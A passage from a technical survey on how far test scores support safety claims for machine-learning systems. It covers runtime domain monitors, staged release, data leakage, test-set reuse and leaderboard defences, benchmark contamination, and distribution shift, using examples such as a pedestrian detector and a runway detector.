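Engineers can also limit the damage from failures that they didn't find. A runtime monitor checks whether the system is still inside its domain during use, and hands control to a person or a simpler system if it isn't. In the pedestrian example, the 3% of images that show night rain account for 0.6 percentage points of the 2.5% error rate. A monitor that flags 90% of these images, and no others, would reduce undetected errors to 1.96% of all images. The car would have to operate without the detector 2.7% of the time.

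Such a monitor could use the domain that *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* derives from recorded data. Each recorded condition $i$ gives any new condition $x$ a score $\alpha_i(x)$ between 0 and 1, which is higher the closer the two are. The method combines the scores of all $N$ recorded conditions:

$$\alpha(x)=1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

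The new condition counts as inside the domain if the result exceeds a threshold. Developers set the threshold with held-out data so that the monitor rejects only a stated share of valid conditions. The method excludes neural networks that learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs because such a network would need its own training, safety evidence and ODD.

A monitor that checks only the parameters someone chose to record is simple, but it can't react to anything else. It would detect unusually heavy rain but not an unusual mural. Ryan and McDermid want monitors to detect conditions that are difficult for the model, which may not include the fog or rain that people struggle with. Engineers would also have to decide how long a system may stay outside its domain before it hands over control. A monitor only helps if the system can then do something safe, which is easier for a car that can pull over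 than for an aircraft about to land.

A backup raises the same question of correlation as a second detector. Bev Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby found a way to avoid this question when the backup is so simple that it may have no faults. They multiply the probability that the main system fails by the probability that the backup has any fault. If a detector fails once in 10,000 demands and an assessor puts the probability of a fault in the emergency brake at one in 1,000, the product is one in 10 million. The calculation assumes that a brake with any fault will fail whenever the detector does, so nobody has to measure how often they fail together. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* notes that any engineer can do the arithmetic. The assessor still has to justify the one in 1,000, and a brake that relies on the detector to see the pedestrian wouldn't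 qualify.

### Releasing a system in stages

A company can also begin with a small release and expand it as evidence accumulates. Field data come from the actual population of uses, which developers couldn't sample before the release. A large fleet also collects them quickly. RAND's 100 cars would need 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles, but 10,000 cars at the same pace would need about six and a half weeks. Kalra and Paddock therefore recommend rules that regulators can adapt as they learn more about the technology.

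Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a rough size for each stage. If a fleet has driven 9 million miles without a serious failure, and there is no other evidence about its safety, it has a 90% chance of driving another million without one. To keep these odds at every stage, a company can increase its total mileage by only about 11% each time. With strong prior evidence, it could expand faster.

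The public bears the risk while the company learns how safe its cars are. If self-driving cars were exactly as safe as human drivers, 275 million miles would cause three deaths on average. The arithmetic also holds only if the software and the conditions of use stay the same between stages. In Zhao's example, a company has already driven the required 69 million death-free miles and then updates its software. It needs another 19 million miles if it is 99% sure that the new version is no less safe, and about 170 million if it is only 80% sure.

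### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case states how the test score, prior evidence, proofs, monitors and field data together support the claim. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), for example, has templates that use conservative Bayesian inference to combine test miles with earlier confidence in a self-driving car. Writing the argument down lets reviewers check whether the pieces of evidence are independent and whether any two rely on the same assumption, though it adds no new evidence. Littlewood and Strigini complained that people often combined evidence informally and unconvincingly. They expected a good development record and a long failure-free test together to justify more confidence than either alone, though not dramatically more.

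Suppose an aircraft may have a catastrophic landing error only once in a billion approaches, and that failing to detect the runway could cause one. A test of 30,000 independent approaches without a miss supports a miss rate of at most one in 10,000. Other safeguards, such as conventional instruments and the pilots, must then catch all but one in 100,000 of the misses, and the safety case needs separate evidence that they do. That evidence has to apply to the approaches on which the detector fails. If low cloud hides the runway from both the camera and the pilot, their failure rates on an average approach can't be multiplied.

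## Whether the test set is still independent of the model

All three views depend on the test cases being new to the model. If a model has memorised some of its test images, its measured error rate will be too low, even if the test set is a random sample. A cell full of memorised images gives no evidence of how the model handles new ones, and a safety case that relies on the score will also understate the error rate.

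A test set's independence from the model is a separate condition from the independence of its cases from one another, which affects how precise the score is. Information about the test cases can reach the model through the training data or through developers who have seen earlier scores.

### How test information gets into training

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) describes leakage as a false relationship between a model's inputs and the correct answers that arises from how people collected, sampled or processed the data. The relationship disappears in real use, so the model does worse there than in the test. The paper distinguishes eight types of leakage, several of which developers can miss even when they set a test set aside.

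Duplicates are the simplest way for a test set to lose its independence. Suppose the developers of the pedestrian detector copy each of their few night-rain images ten times to balance the data before setting aside a random fifth for testing. Almost every night-rain image in the test set will have a copy in the training set.

Developers can also leak information from the test set into the model when they prepare the data. If they fill in missing values with averages over the whole data set, or use all the data to choose the model's inputs, the test cases influence the model. They have to calculate the averages and choose the inputs using only the training data.

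Sometimes an input gives away the answer. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a model for predicting high blood pressure whose inputs included whether the patient took drugs for it. Schweighofer and colleagues give a less obvious example, a model that identifies birds by their calls. If the recordings of each species come from a different source, and each source compresses its audio differently, the model can learn to recognise the compression. A random split doesn't reveal this, because the training and test recordings have the same flaw.

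Splitting time-ordered data at random can also cause leakage. If developers split stock prices this way, the model trains on some prices from after the dates it has to predict. They can avoid this by testing only on the most recent data.

#### The same patient on both sides

The best-known example of a shared group comes from a 2017 paper by Rajpurkar and colleagues, which described a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. According to Schweighofer and colleagues, the data set had 112,120 images from only 30,805 patients, and the first version of the paper split the images at random, 80% for training and 20% for validation. Many patients therefore had images in both sets. If a patient has four images and one is in the validation set, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the other three is in the training set.

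Some patients had images in both the training and test sets, so the model could memorise features of a particular patient and use them to predict the diagnosis. A search for duplicates would have missed this overlap because no image appeared twice. Later versions kept all of a patient's images in the same set, and the measured performance fell.

Whether a group that appears in both the training and test sets counts as leakage depends on what the developers want to claim. Hospitals want to diagnose new patients, so the test patients must not appear in the training set. Durand and colleagues deliberately train their runway detector on every runway where the aircraft is expected to land, at 65 airports and some alternates, and call this "healthy" overfitting. They separate the training and test sets only by landing, so images from the same landing never appear in both. This is reasonable as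 long as the aircraft keeps to those runways. The same test score would be misleading for an airport that was not in the training data.

#### How common leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews in which researchers reported such errors in their own fields. In 2022 they had 20 reviews from 17 fields, covering 329 affected papers. The journal version, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), reports 294 affected papers in 17 fields. The running list on the project's Princeton University website, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews covering 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024.

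These totals depend partly on judgement. For one review of 62 radiology papers, the 2022 version counts all 62 as affected, while the later list counts 16. The totals also don't show what share of all papers have leakage, because Kapoor and Narayanan looked for reviews that had found errors. They consider their count a lower bound, since most reviewers read only the papers, not the code.

Kapoor and Narayanan's case study of civil war prediction shows how much leakage can matter. Political scientists had published several papers in leading journals claiming that complex models predict civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan reran the analyses and found leakage in all four papers that made the comparison. In three, the leakage came from how missing values were filled in, and in the fourth, from inputs that were proxies for civil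 war. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression. Readers could not have found any of these errors from the papers alone.

### Many models, one test set

Even with a perfect split, a test set can lose its independence if developers use it repeatedly. A little reuse does little harm if they choose all the models beforehand. For a single model and $n$ independent cases, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured error rate $\hat e$ is far from the true rate $e$:

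$$\Pr\left(|\hat e-e|>\varepsilon\right)\le 2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

With $k$ models, the chance that at least one of the measurements is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most the sum of the separate chances, or $2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. Setting this equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 test cases and a $\delta$ of 5%, one model's measured error rate is within 1.4 percentage points of its true error rate. For 1,000 models, all the measurements are within 2.3 points, and for a million, within 3.0. The margin grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of models.

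Developers rarely choose all their models before testing. They look at a score, change something and test again. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that uses this feedback to raise a test score without any knowledge of the subject. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions and the attacker submits 1,000 sets of random answers. About half of them will score slightly above 50% by luck. The attacker keeps those and answers each question by majority vote among them.

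Each set that the attacker keeps agrees with the correct answers about 50.4% of the time. A vote among 500 such sets adds up these small advantages and scores about 57%. On new questions, the same vote would still score 50%, so the measured score is seven points too high, three times the limit for 1,000 models.

The limit fails because it assumes a fixed list of models, but the attacker's last submission depends on which of the earlier 1,000 scored above 50%. There are $2^{1000}$ possible patterns, and the list has to include the model each pattern would produce. With $k=2^{1000}$, the formula still holds, but it only guarantees that the score is within 19 points of the true value.

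Honest developers can make the same mistake without noticing. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 held-out cases and 10,000 inputs per case. They assigned the labels at random, so no model could be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on new data. The analyst kept only inputs that seemed to predict the label in both sets, then built a model that combined the 500 that looked most predictive in the training data by vote. The model scored over 63% on the held-out data and about 50% on fresh data. The held-out score was misleading because the analyst had already used the held-out data to choose inputs, a check that can seem like a precaution.

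### Limiting what each test reveals

Developers could collect a new test set after every round, but that is expensive. Dwork and colleagues instead put a program between the analyst and the held-out data. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, works as follows:

1. The analyst submits a model, and the program calculates its score on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. The program checks whether the two scores differ by more than a threshold, such as four percentage points, after adding some random noise to the threshold.
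3. If they don't, it returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
4. If they do, it returns the held-out score with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

For example, if a model scores 80% in training and 78% on the held-out data, the analyst receives the answer "80%" and uses none of the budget. If it scores 95% in training and 78% on the held-out data, the analyst receives an answer near 78% and uses part of the budget. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any answer can depend on a single record. If the answers hardly depend on individual records, the analyst can't use them to fit a model to those records.

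In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the inputs slightly informative, the analyst could still find a good model using Thresholdout. In theory, Thresholdout can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, if few of the models overfit.

But the proven guarantee needs far more data than most developers have. To answer 1,000 questions to within five points, with a budget of ten and 95% confidence, the proof's constants require about 69 million held-out cases. Dwork and colleagues say that these settings are not meant for direct use, and they used less noise in their experiment. Large neural networks can also score almost perfectly on their training data, in which case nearly every question would use some of the budget. Developers could avoid this by comparing the held-out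 score with a score on separate validation data, since the proof doesn't require the comparison data to be the data that trained the model.

#### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt wanted a simpler method for competitions, where participants submit answers repeatedly and a public leaderboard shows their best scores. The organiser doesn't need to give an accurate score for every submission, only for the best one so far. Their algorithm, the Ladder, therefore compares each new submission's error rate with the previous best. If the new rate is lower by more than a fixed step, the organiser publishes it, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise, the participant sees the previous best score again.

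This defeats most of the attack with random answers. A set of answers that scores 50.4% instead of 50% improves by less than the step, so the attacker can't tell it from one that scores 49.6%. With a step of five points, no participant can improve more than about 20 times, which greatly reduces the number of possible feedback histories. Blum and Hardt count these histories and apply the formula for a fixed list of models to all of them. By their argument, with 10,000 test cases and 95% confidence, the published best score is within about 16 points of the true score after 1,000 submissions, and within about 19 points after a million. These limits are loose, but they barely grow with the number of submissions, whereas the error on an ordinary leaderboard can grow with its square root.

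A good step is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets it automatically. This version compares each new submission, case by case, with the previous best and publishes a score only if the improvement is larger than chance would explain. When they attacked it in a simulation with 4,000 leaderboard labels, its scores were only slightly biased, while those of an ordinary leaderboard quickly became unreliable.

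They then used the Ladder to recalculate the ranking of a real competition with 1,785 submissions on Kaggle, a website that hosts such contests. The new ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's. This shows that the Ladder does little harm to honest participants, but not that they needed it, because this competition had shown little overfitting.

Participants can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test cases needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

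### Why competitions show little overfitting

These attacks and simulations show what can happen, but not how often it does. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle divides each test set into a public part, whose scores participants see during the competition, and a private part, which determines the winner. If participants had overfitted to the public part, their public scores would be higher than their private ones.

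They found little sign of overfitting. In 33 of the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy, the public and private scores agreed closely overall. In the exception, the organisers confirmed that the public and private test sets did not come from the same distribution. Among the top tenth of submissions, which had the most opportunity to overfit, two more competitions also had notable gaps between the two scores. One had a public test set of 90 cases, and the other had about 4,000 cases from only seven people. Elsewhere, the differences were typically below one percentage point.

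There was probably some overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues found more large gaps than they would expect from chance alone, especially among the top submissions. But many participants use similar models, which makes these calculations of chance unreliable, and in very large test sets even a tiny gap is statistically significant.

Researchers have proposed several reasons why reuse does so little damage:

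- Most people only check whether a new model beats their previous best, and ignore it if it doesn't. Blum and Hardt point out that these people are in effect following the Ladder on their own.
- Competing models tend to make the same mistakes, as *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues. If two models disagree on only 2% of 10,000 cases, chance will typically shift the difference between their scores by no more than 0.14 points. For two unrelated models with error rates of 10%, the figure is 0.42 points. A thousand similar models therefore give luck less room than a thousand unrelated ones.
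- Many tests have more than two possible answers. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) studies this effect. In a yes-or-no test, learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one. With 1,000 possible answers, it leaves 999.

Results on ImageNet, a large image collection, support the same conclusion. Models that did better on its heavily used test set also did better on a newly collected one.

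The evidence from Kaggle is strong for ordinary competitions, but Kaggle hides the test labels and limits how often people can submit, so the study doesn't cover developers who have the test set on their own computers. Comparing public and private scores also can't detect leakage that affects both parts of the test set. If one patient's chest X-rays appeared in the training data and in both parts, the two scores would be equally inflated and would still agree.

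A gap of one percentage point may also be too large for a safety claim, though it hardly matters for a model that is right 55% of the time. The runway detector of Durand and colleagues is allowed to miss at most one runway in 10,000, and one percentage point is a hundred times that limit.

### Test questions that the model has already read

Publishing a test set's questions and answers reveals all of it at once, whereas repeated scoring reveals it gradually. Developers train large language models on web text, which can include public benchmarks, the test sets many developers use to compare their models. A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers are in the training data.

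Suppose a model would answer a share $a$ of the questions correctly without help, and it has memorised the answers to a share $c$, chosen without regard to difficulty. It will then score

$$c+(1-c)\,a$$

A model with a true accuracy of 60% scores 64% if it has memorised a tenth of the test answers, and 80% if it has memorised half.

People who have access to the training data can search it for the test questions. An exact search misses translations and rewordings, while a looser one also finds harmless text on the same topic. Outsiders, who usually have only the model, can give it the first half of a question and see whether it reproduces the rest. A model that reproduces a long and unusual question word for word was almost certainly trained on it, but a model that can't may still have learned the answer. Schweighofer and colleagues, who discuss such methods as threats to privacy, note that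 researchers have recovered individual training examples from generative models under certain conditions. They also mention membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular example was in the training data.

Neither method shows how much the score has risen. To measure that, testers can write new questions in the same way as the old ones and compare the results. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between scores of 64% and 60%, they need about 2,300 questions in each set. They also have to check that the new questions aren't harder. An older model, whose training ended before the benchmark came out, can serve as a control. If it does equally well on both sets and the newer model does worse on the new one, contamination is the more likely explanation.

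Testers can protect a benchmark in several ways, each with a drawback:

| Remedy | How it protects the test | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Private set | Nobody outside the testing organisation sees the questions or answers | Outsiders can't check the questions for errors, and repeated scores still reveal information |
| Refreshed set | Testers replace the questions before many developers have adapted to them | New questions may be easier or harder, so scores from different years aren't directly comparable |
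| Post-dated set | All the questions come from after the model's training data ends | Every new model needs a later set, and recent questions may just restate old ones |

A private test set also becomes less private with use. If testers send the questions to a model that runs on its developer's computers, the developer could record them. The testers then need either a contract that forbids this or a copy of the model to run themselves.

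For a pedestrian detector, a post-dated set would consist of images from new drives, recorded after the developers had finalised the model. This is close to the random sample drawn after training that Nessler and colleagues demand. The later date alone doesn't make the set independent, because a new drive along a street from the training data would show the same buildings, signs and parked cars.

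### Who should hold the test data

Schweighofer and colleagues say that developers should not be able to inspect the test data at all. Someone who has looked at the test images can design a model that suits those images, even without copying anything.

AMLAS, the safety process from the University of York, separates the data into three sets. Developers fit and tune the model on the development data, then check it on internal test data. The model is tested on the verification data only once they consider it ready for release. Hawkins and colleagues want to keep the verification data hidden from developers because developers can nearly always find a model that gets one failed case right. For example, if they know that a detector missed a child behind a red van, they can train it to find that child while it still misses children behind other vans.

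Hawkins and colleagues want the people who gather verification data to look for realistic ways the model could fail, and to test it "to breaking point". This makes the verification set harder than normal use. Keeping the set secret keeps it independent of the model, but the model's error rate on it still isn't an estimate of the average error rate in the domain.

They also want independence to be proportionate to how critical the model is. For a medical model, developers might take the verification data from different hospitals, and for more critical uses, a separate team or organisation might carry out the verification. The verifiers keep a log of what they did to prevent leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a similar record for scientists, a "model info sheet" in which researchers justify each claim that their data are free of leakage, though according to the Princeton website, others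 can verify the sheet only if they can rerun the analysis.

Durand and colleagues describe how a certification team in aviation could keep the test set independent of the model. The team receives the data from every collection campaign first, keeps a portion for the test set, and releases the rest to the developers. It also stores a digital fingerprint of each file so that it can detect any later changes to the data. The developers hand over a finished model, and the certification team runs the test and returns the results. If the model fails, the team may describe the general conditions in which it failed, but doesn't release the failed cases for retraining.

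The formula for many models shows how much such feedback can weaken the guarantee on the test's accuracy. Suppose the team has 10,000 independent test cases and tests up to ten versions of a model, stopping at the first that passes. If the team reports only "pass" or "fail", each new version can only follow an unbroken run of failures, so the developers can produce at most ten different models. The measured error rates are then within 1.7 percentage points of the true rates, with 95% confidence. If the team instead responds to each failure with one of 1,000 possible descriptions, the number of possible models rises to about $10^{27}$, and the limit grows to 5.7 points. The developers will learn more from the descriptions, but the team will need about 11 times as many test cases to keep the limit at 1.7 points.

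Careful custody also can't make up for a small test set. Durand and colleagues' certification set contains 3,488 images from only nine flights. If errors within a flight had a correlation of 0.1, those images would provide about as much information as 88 independent ones.

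## Whether a test score holds when conditions of use differ

Even a perfect test on a secret random sample applies only to the conditions the sample came from. Conditions change when companies sell their cars in new countries, hospitals buy new scanners, or people change their minds about what a system should do. Researchers call such a difference between test and use a distribution shift, and its effect on the score depends on what changed.

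### Inputs, frequencies and correct answers

In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer for each input stays the same. Suppose the makers of the pedestrian detector start selling it in a darker, rainier country. Night rain now makes up 20% of driving instead of 3%, and the rest is dry days (40%), rainy days (25%) and dry nights (15%). If the error rate in each cell stays the same, the overall error rate rises from 2.5% to 6.15%. Testers can calculate the new rate from the old results by reweighting the cells, but only if night rain looks the same on camera in both countries.

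In a label shift, how often each correct answer occurs changes, while the inputs that go with each answer stay the same. Take a hospital alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that detects 80% of patients with sepsis and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have sepsis, it gives 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so 47% of the alarms are correct. In a ward where only 20 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, it gives 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so only 14% are correct. Accuracy, the share of all patients classified correctly, goes from 89% to 89.8%, so a tester who looks only at accuracy would miss the problem.

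In a concept shift, the inputs stay the same but the correct answers change. For example, a new rule might require the detector to treat people on electric scooters as pedestrians. If 2% of images show a scooter rider and nobody else, and the detector flags none of these riders, the rule raises its error rate by two percentage points.

### What a non-random sample costs

Test data can differ from real use on the first day of sales, because developers seldom draw them at random. They collect images where it is convenient, and those images may be easier than average. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an identity for the resulting error. Suppose there are $N$ cases in total and the testers have a share $f$ of them. Let $\rho$ be the correlation, across all $N$ cases, between being in the test set and being a case that the model gets wrong. If $\hat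 e$ is the measured error rate and $e$ the true one, then

$$\hat e-e=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{e(1-e)}$$

This follows from algebra, so it holds however the testers got their sample, as long as the labels are correct. Random sampling keeps the correlation close to zero, typically around $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.0001 when $N$ is a hundred million cases.

Suppose the pedestrian detector will process a hundred million images, its true error rate is 2.5%, and the testers have a million of those images. If the correlation between an image being in the test set and the detector getting it wrong is −0.005, the measured error rate will be about 1.7%. The usual 95% interval extends only about 0.03 percentage points either side, so the testers will be very confident of a wrong answer. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

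He also calculates how large a random sample would be equally accurate:

$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{f}{1-f}\times\frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

With an $f$ of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.005, the million images are worth no more than about 400 random ones.

Even a correlation as small as 0.005 means here that the testers collected 0.69% of the images the detector gets wrong and 1.01% of those it gets right, so an image it gets wrong was about a third less likely to end up in the test set. That could easily happen if the drivers who collected the images preferred good weather. Collecting ten times as many images in the same way would leave the ratio of the two percentages, and therefore the bias, unchanged.

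Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election. Survey data suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between reporting one's voting intention and supporting Donald Trump. With that correlation, an estimate based on the answers of 2.3 million voters would be about as accurate as one based on a random sample of 400. Meng could calculate the correlation only because the election result was known. A sample contains no direct information about the cases missing from it, so testers can't estimate the corresponding correlation from the test set alone.

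*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) found the same paradox in surveys about COVID-19 vaccines. Two surveys, with about 250,000 and 75,000 responses a week, overestimated how many adults had received a first dose, compared with official records. The team behind one of them replied in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that no single number can show whether a survey suits every purpose, and that the correlation doesn't help judge how well a survey tracks trends. Similarly, a test set of easy images gives the wrong error rate but may still show correctly which of two models is better.

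Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, apply Meng's identity to image test sets and conclude that there is "little statistical foundation" for evaluating models with them. They calculate that, with a correlation of 0.1 between whether an image is in the test set and whether the model gets it right, testers would need half of all possible images to get within five percentage points of the true accuracy. But Meng also shows that the correlation can't be large when the sample is a tiny share of the population, which limits what this calculation proves. If testers have a billionth of all images and the model gets half of them wrong, the correlation can't exceed about 0.00003. Goldman and Tsotsos are still right that the identity by itself guarantees nothing about a convenience sample, however large.

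They do describe a case where something close to random sampling is possible. A hospital can collect every X-ray it takes in a year. If its X-rays change little from year to year, the collection can serve as a random sample of its future X-rays. Using the collection for other hospitals in the area also requires assuming that their X-rays are similar.

### A careful attempt to repeat a test

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested how much a score depends on how the images were collected. They built new test sets for ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10 benchmark, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid online workers to mark the ones that matched each label. The resulting test set had 10,000 images.

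Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 83% to 72%. Chance could explain only about one point of the drop. Overfitting to the old test set was also an unlikely cause, because the most recent models would then have gained little on the new images. Each percentage point gained on the old ImageNet test came with a gain of 1.1 points on the new one, and the models' ranking hardly changed.

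Recht and colleagues suspected that the new images were slightly harder. For each image, they knew what share of the workers had accepted the label, so they built three versions of the new ImageNet set:

| Rule for choosing images | Average share of workers who accepted the label | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the shares in the old set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Take images with a share of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
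| Take the images with the highest shares | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three versions contain correctly labelled photographs from the same source, yet average accuracy differs by 14 points between them. A written ODD would probably not specify how readily people recognise an object, so checking that the test set covered the ODD would not have revealed the difference.

A year later, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that much of the drop came from a subtle mistake in matching the two sets. With only about ten workers per image, the measured shares were noisy. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to taking a pile of double-headed coins and a pile of fair coins, and flipping each coin ten times. A few fair coins will land heads every time and seem to match the double-headed ones, but they will land heads less often if flipped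 again. Similarly, some of the new images had high shares by luck.

Engstrom and colleagues showed each image from ImageNet and its replication, ImageNet-v2, to 40 workers. On average, 85.2% of workers judged that an ImageNet image matched its label, compared with 80.7% for ImageNet-v2. After they corrected for bias in how the two sets had been matched, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in model accuracy remained unexplained. The models therefore generalised better than the original replication study suggested, but the team behind that study had made the new test harder without noticing, despite their care. The size of the drop applies to image classifiers of 2019 and earlier, but matching two sets of photographs is difficult whichever model is tested.

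### When one score predicts another

If models keep their ranking on new data, developers might be able to predict a model's score in new conditions from its score on the original test set. Miller, Taori and colleagues tested this in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), using more than 3,000 models and many pairs of test sets. They plotted each model's accuracy on data like its training data against its accuracy on different data, and the points often lay almost on a straight line.

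The line appears after a change of scale. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the relationship is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy})=u\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy})+v$$

where $u$ and $v$ depend on the two data sets but not on the model. Suppose that, for a move to a new city, $u$ is 1 and $v$ is −0.3. A detector with a 2.5% error rate in the old city will then have one of about 4.8% in the new city, and a detector with a 1% error rate will have one of about 2.1%.

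Recht and colleagues had suggested how such a line could arise. Suppose every image has a difficulty $\tau$, every model has a skill $s$, and the model classifies the image correctly with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the model's accuracy is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to accuracy on each test set gives a linear function of skill, so the scaled accuracies on two test sets also lie on a line. Recht and colleagues stress that this is only an illustration. It assumes that the same images are hard for all models, which may not be true if the models rely on different features.

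Miller and colleagues used $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect fit, to measure how closely the models followed the line. For satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and new ones from 2016 to 2018, $R^2$ was 0.98. For photographs of wild animals from cameras in new locations, $R^2$ was 0.88 for models first trained on ImageNet, but only 0.54 for the others.

For tissue samples from cancer patients, a model's accuracy at the hospitals in its training data was almost useless for predicting its accuracy at a new hospital that stained and scanned its slides differently. Among models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Artificially varying the training images reduced this spread but didn't eliminate it.

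Drawing even a reliable line requires labelled data from the new conditions, and a developer who has that data can test the model on it directly. The line saves work mainly for later models, if they resemble the ones used to draw it.

### Models that tie on the test and differ in use

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give one reason why a held-out test score may not predict the score under different conditions. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. Nothing in the process selects for the models that will work in use.

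Researchers trained the same image classifier 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the network's starting values. All 50 models scored within a few tenths of a point of 75.9% on the ordinary test images. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, they averaged 19.7%, and the standard deviation of their scores rose from 0.1 to 2.4 points. A model's rank on the ordinary test did little to predict its rank on the pixelated images.

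D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. The versions' performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. The performance of ten versions of a skin-disease model also varied more within some skin types than overall, although chance could explain most of that variation.

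These findings are consistent with the straight lines because D'Amour and colleagues compared models with nearly equal test scores, whereas Miller and colleagues included both weak and strong models. Similarly, age predicts height well among children of all ages but is little help in ranking a class of ten-year-olds by height. A developer choosing between two models with nearly equal scores therefore needs to test them in the new conditions.

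Underspecification also differs from the case where using the wrong feature improves a model's performance on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer model that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Every good model trained on those pictures would tend to use the ink, whatever its random seed, and doing so would raise its score on a held-out set with the same marks.

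### Recent work on predicting the loss

Research from 2025 and 2026 has clarified when a better test score can mean worse performance in use. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) analyses features that, like the ink marks, correlate with the right answer in the training data but don't determine it. Relying on such a feature can reduce error on held-out data from the same source. If that correlation then disappears, the minimum possible error rises with the model's reliance on the feature.

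*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows an extreme case in a simulation. Shape determines the correct answer, but colour matches that answer in 98% of training cases and only 2% of later ones. An ordinary model learned to use colour and got about 99% of the training cases right, but only 14% of the later ones. A model that used only shape scored about 85% on both. A developer who compared the two models on a held-out set from the training source would have chosen the wrong one. Few real correlations reverse so completely, but a weaker change can still alter which model scores higher.

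Because labels are expensive, many researchers would like to use unlabelled field data to estimate how much accuracy a model loses. Some methods use the model's confidence, and others check how often several models agree. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of such methods, found that they fail when a strong but misleading correlation links subgroups to the correct answers. Methods that rely on agreement fail because models that use the same misleading cue, such as colour, will agree even when they are wrong.

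The methods did better without such correlations. When *ODP-Bench* tested five of them on separate categories of images, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual performance ranged from 0.64 to 0.79 across the categories. A value of 1 would mean a perfect ranking. But a safety claim depends on the error rate, and even a perfect ranking doesn't show whether that rate is 2% or 6%.

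Perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the right answers, can also be a misleading guide to accuracy on unfamiliar data. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) compared versions of a model saved at different points in training. On familiar data, perplexity tracked performance closely, with a correlation of −0.94. On unfamiliar data, the most accurate version had one of the worst perplexities, because it was very confident when it was wrong.

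Another idea is to check whether the network represents new inputs similarly to its training data. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) tested this with 50 versions of a model that classifies radar images. On most of the data sets, the share of inputs that resembled the training data in this way had no meaningful correlation with accuracy. On the one exception, the correlation was at most 0.36.

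Accuracy can also mislead when it is used to fit the line relating scores under old conditions to scores under new ones. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) notes that shifts often come with a change in how common each answer is, and that accuracy may not reflect this. For example, a model that never predicts a disease is 95% accurate if 5% of patients have it and 99% accurate if 1% do. The paper therefore also plots a score that gives rare and common answers equal weight.

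On this evidence, unlabelled data can give developers a reason to check a model but can't replace the check. No method that uses only inputs can detect a pure concept shift, because the distribution of inputs doesn't change.

### The Epic sepsis model

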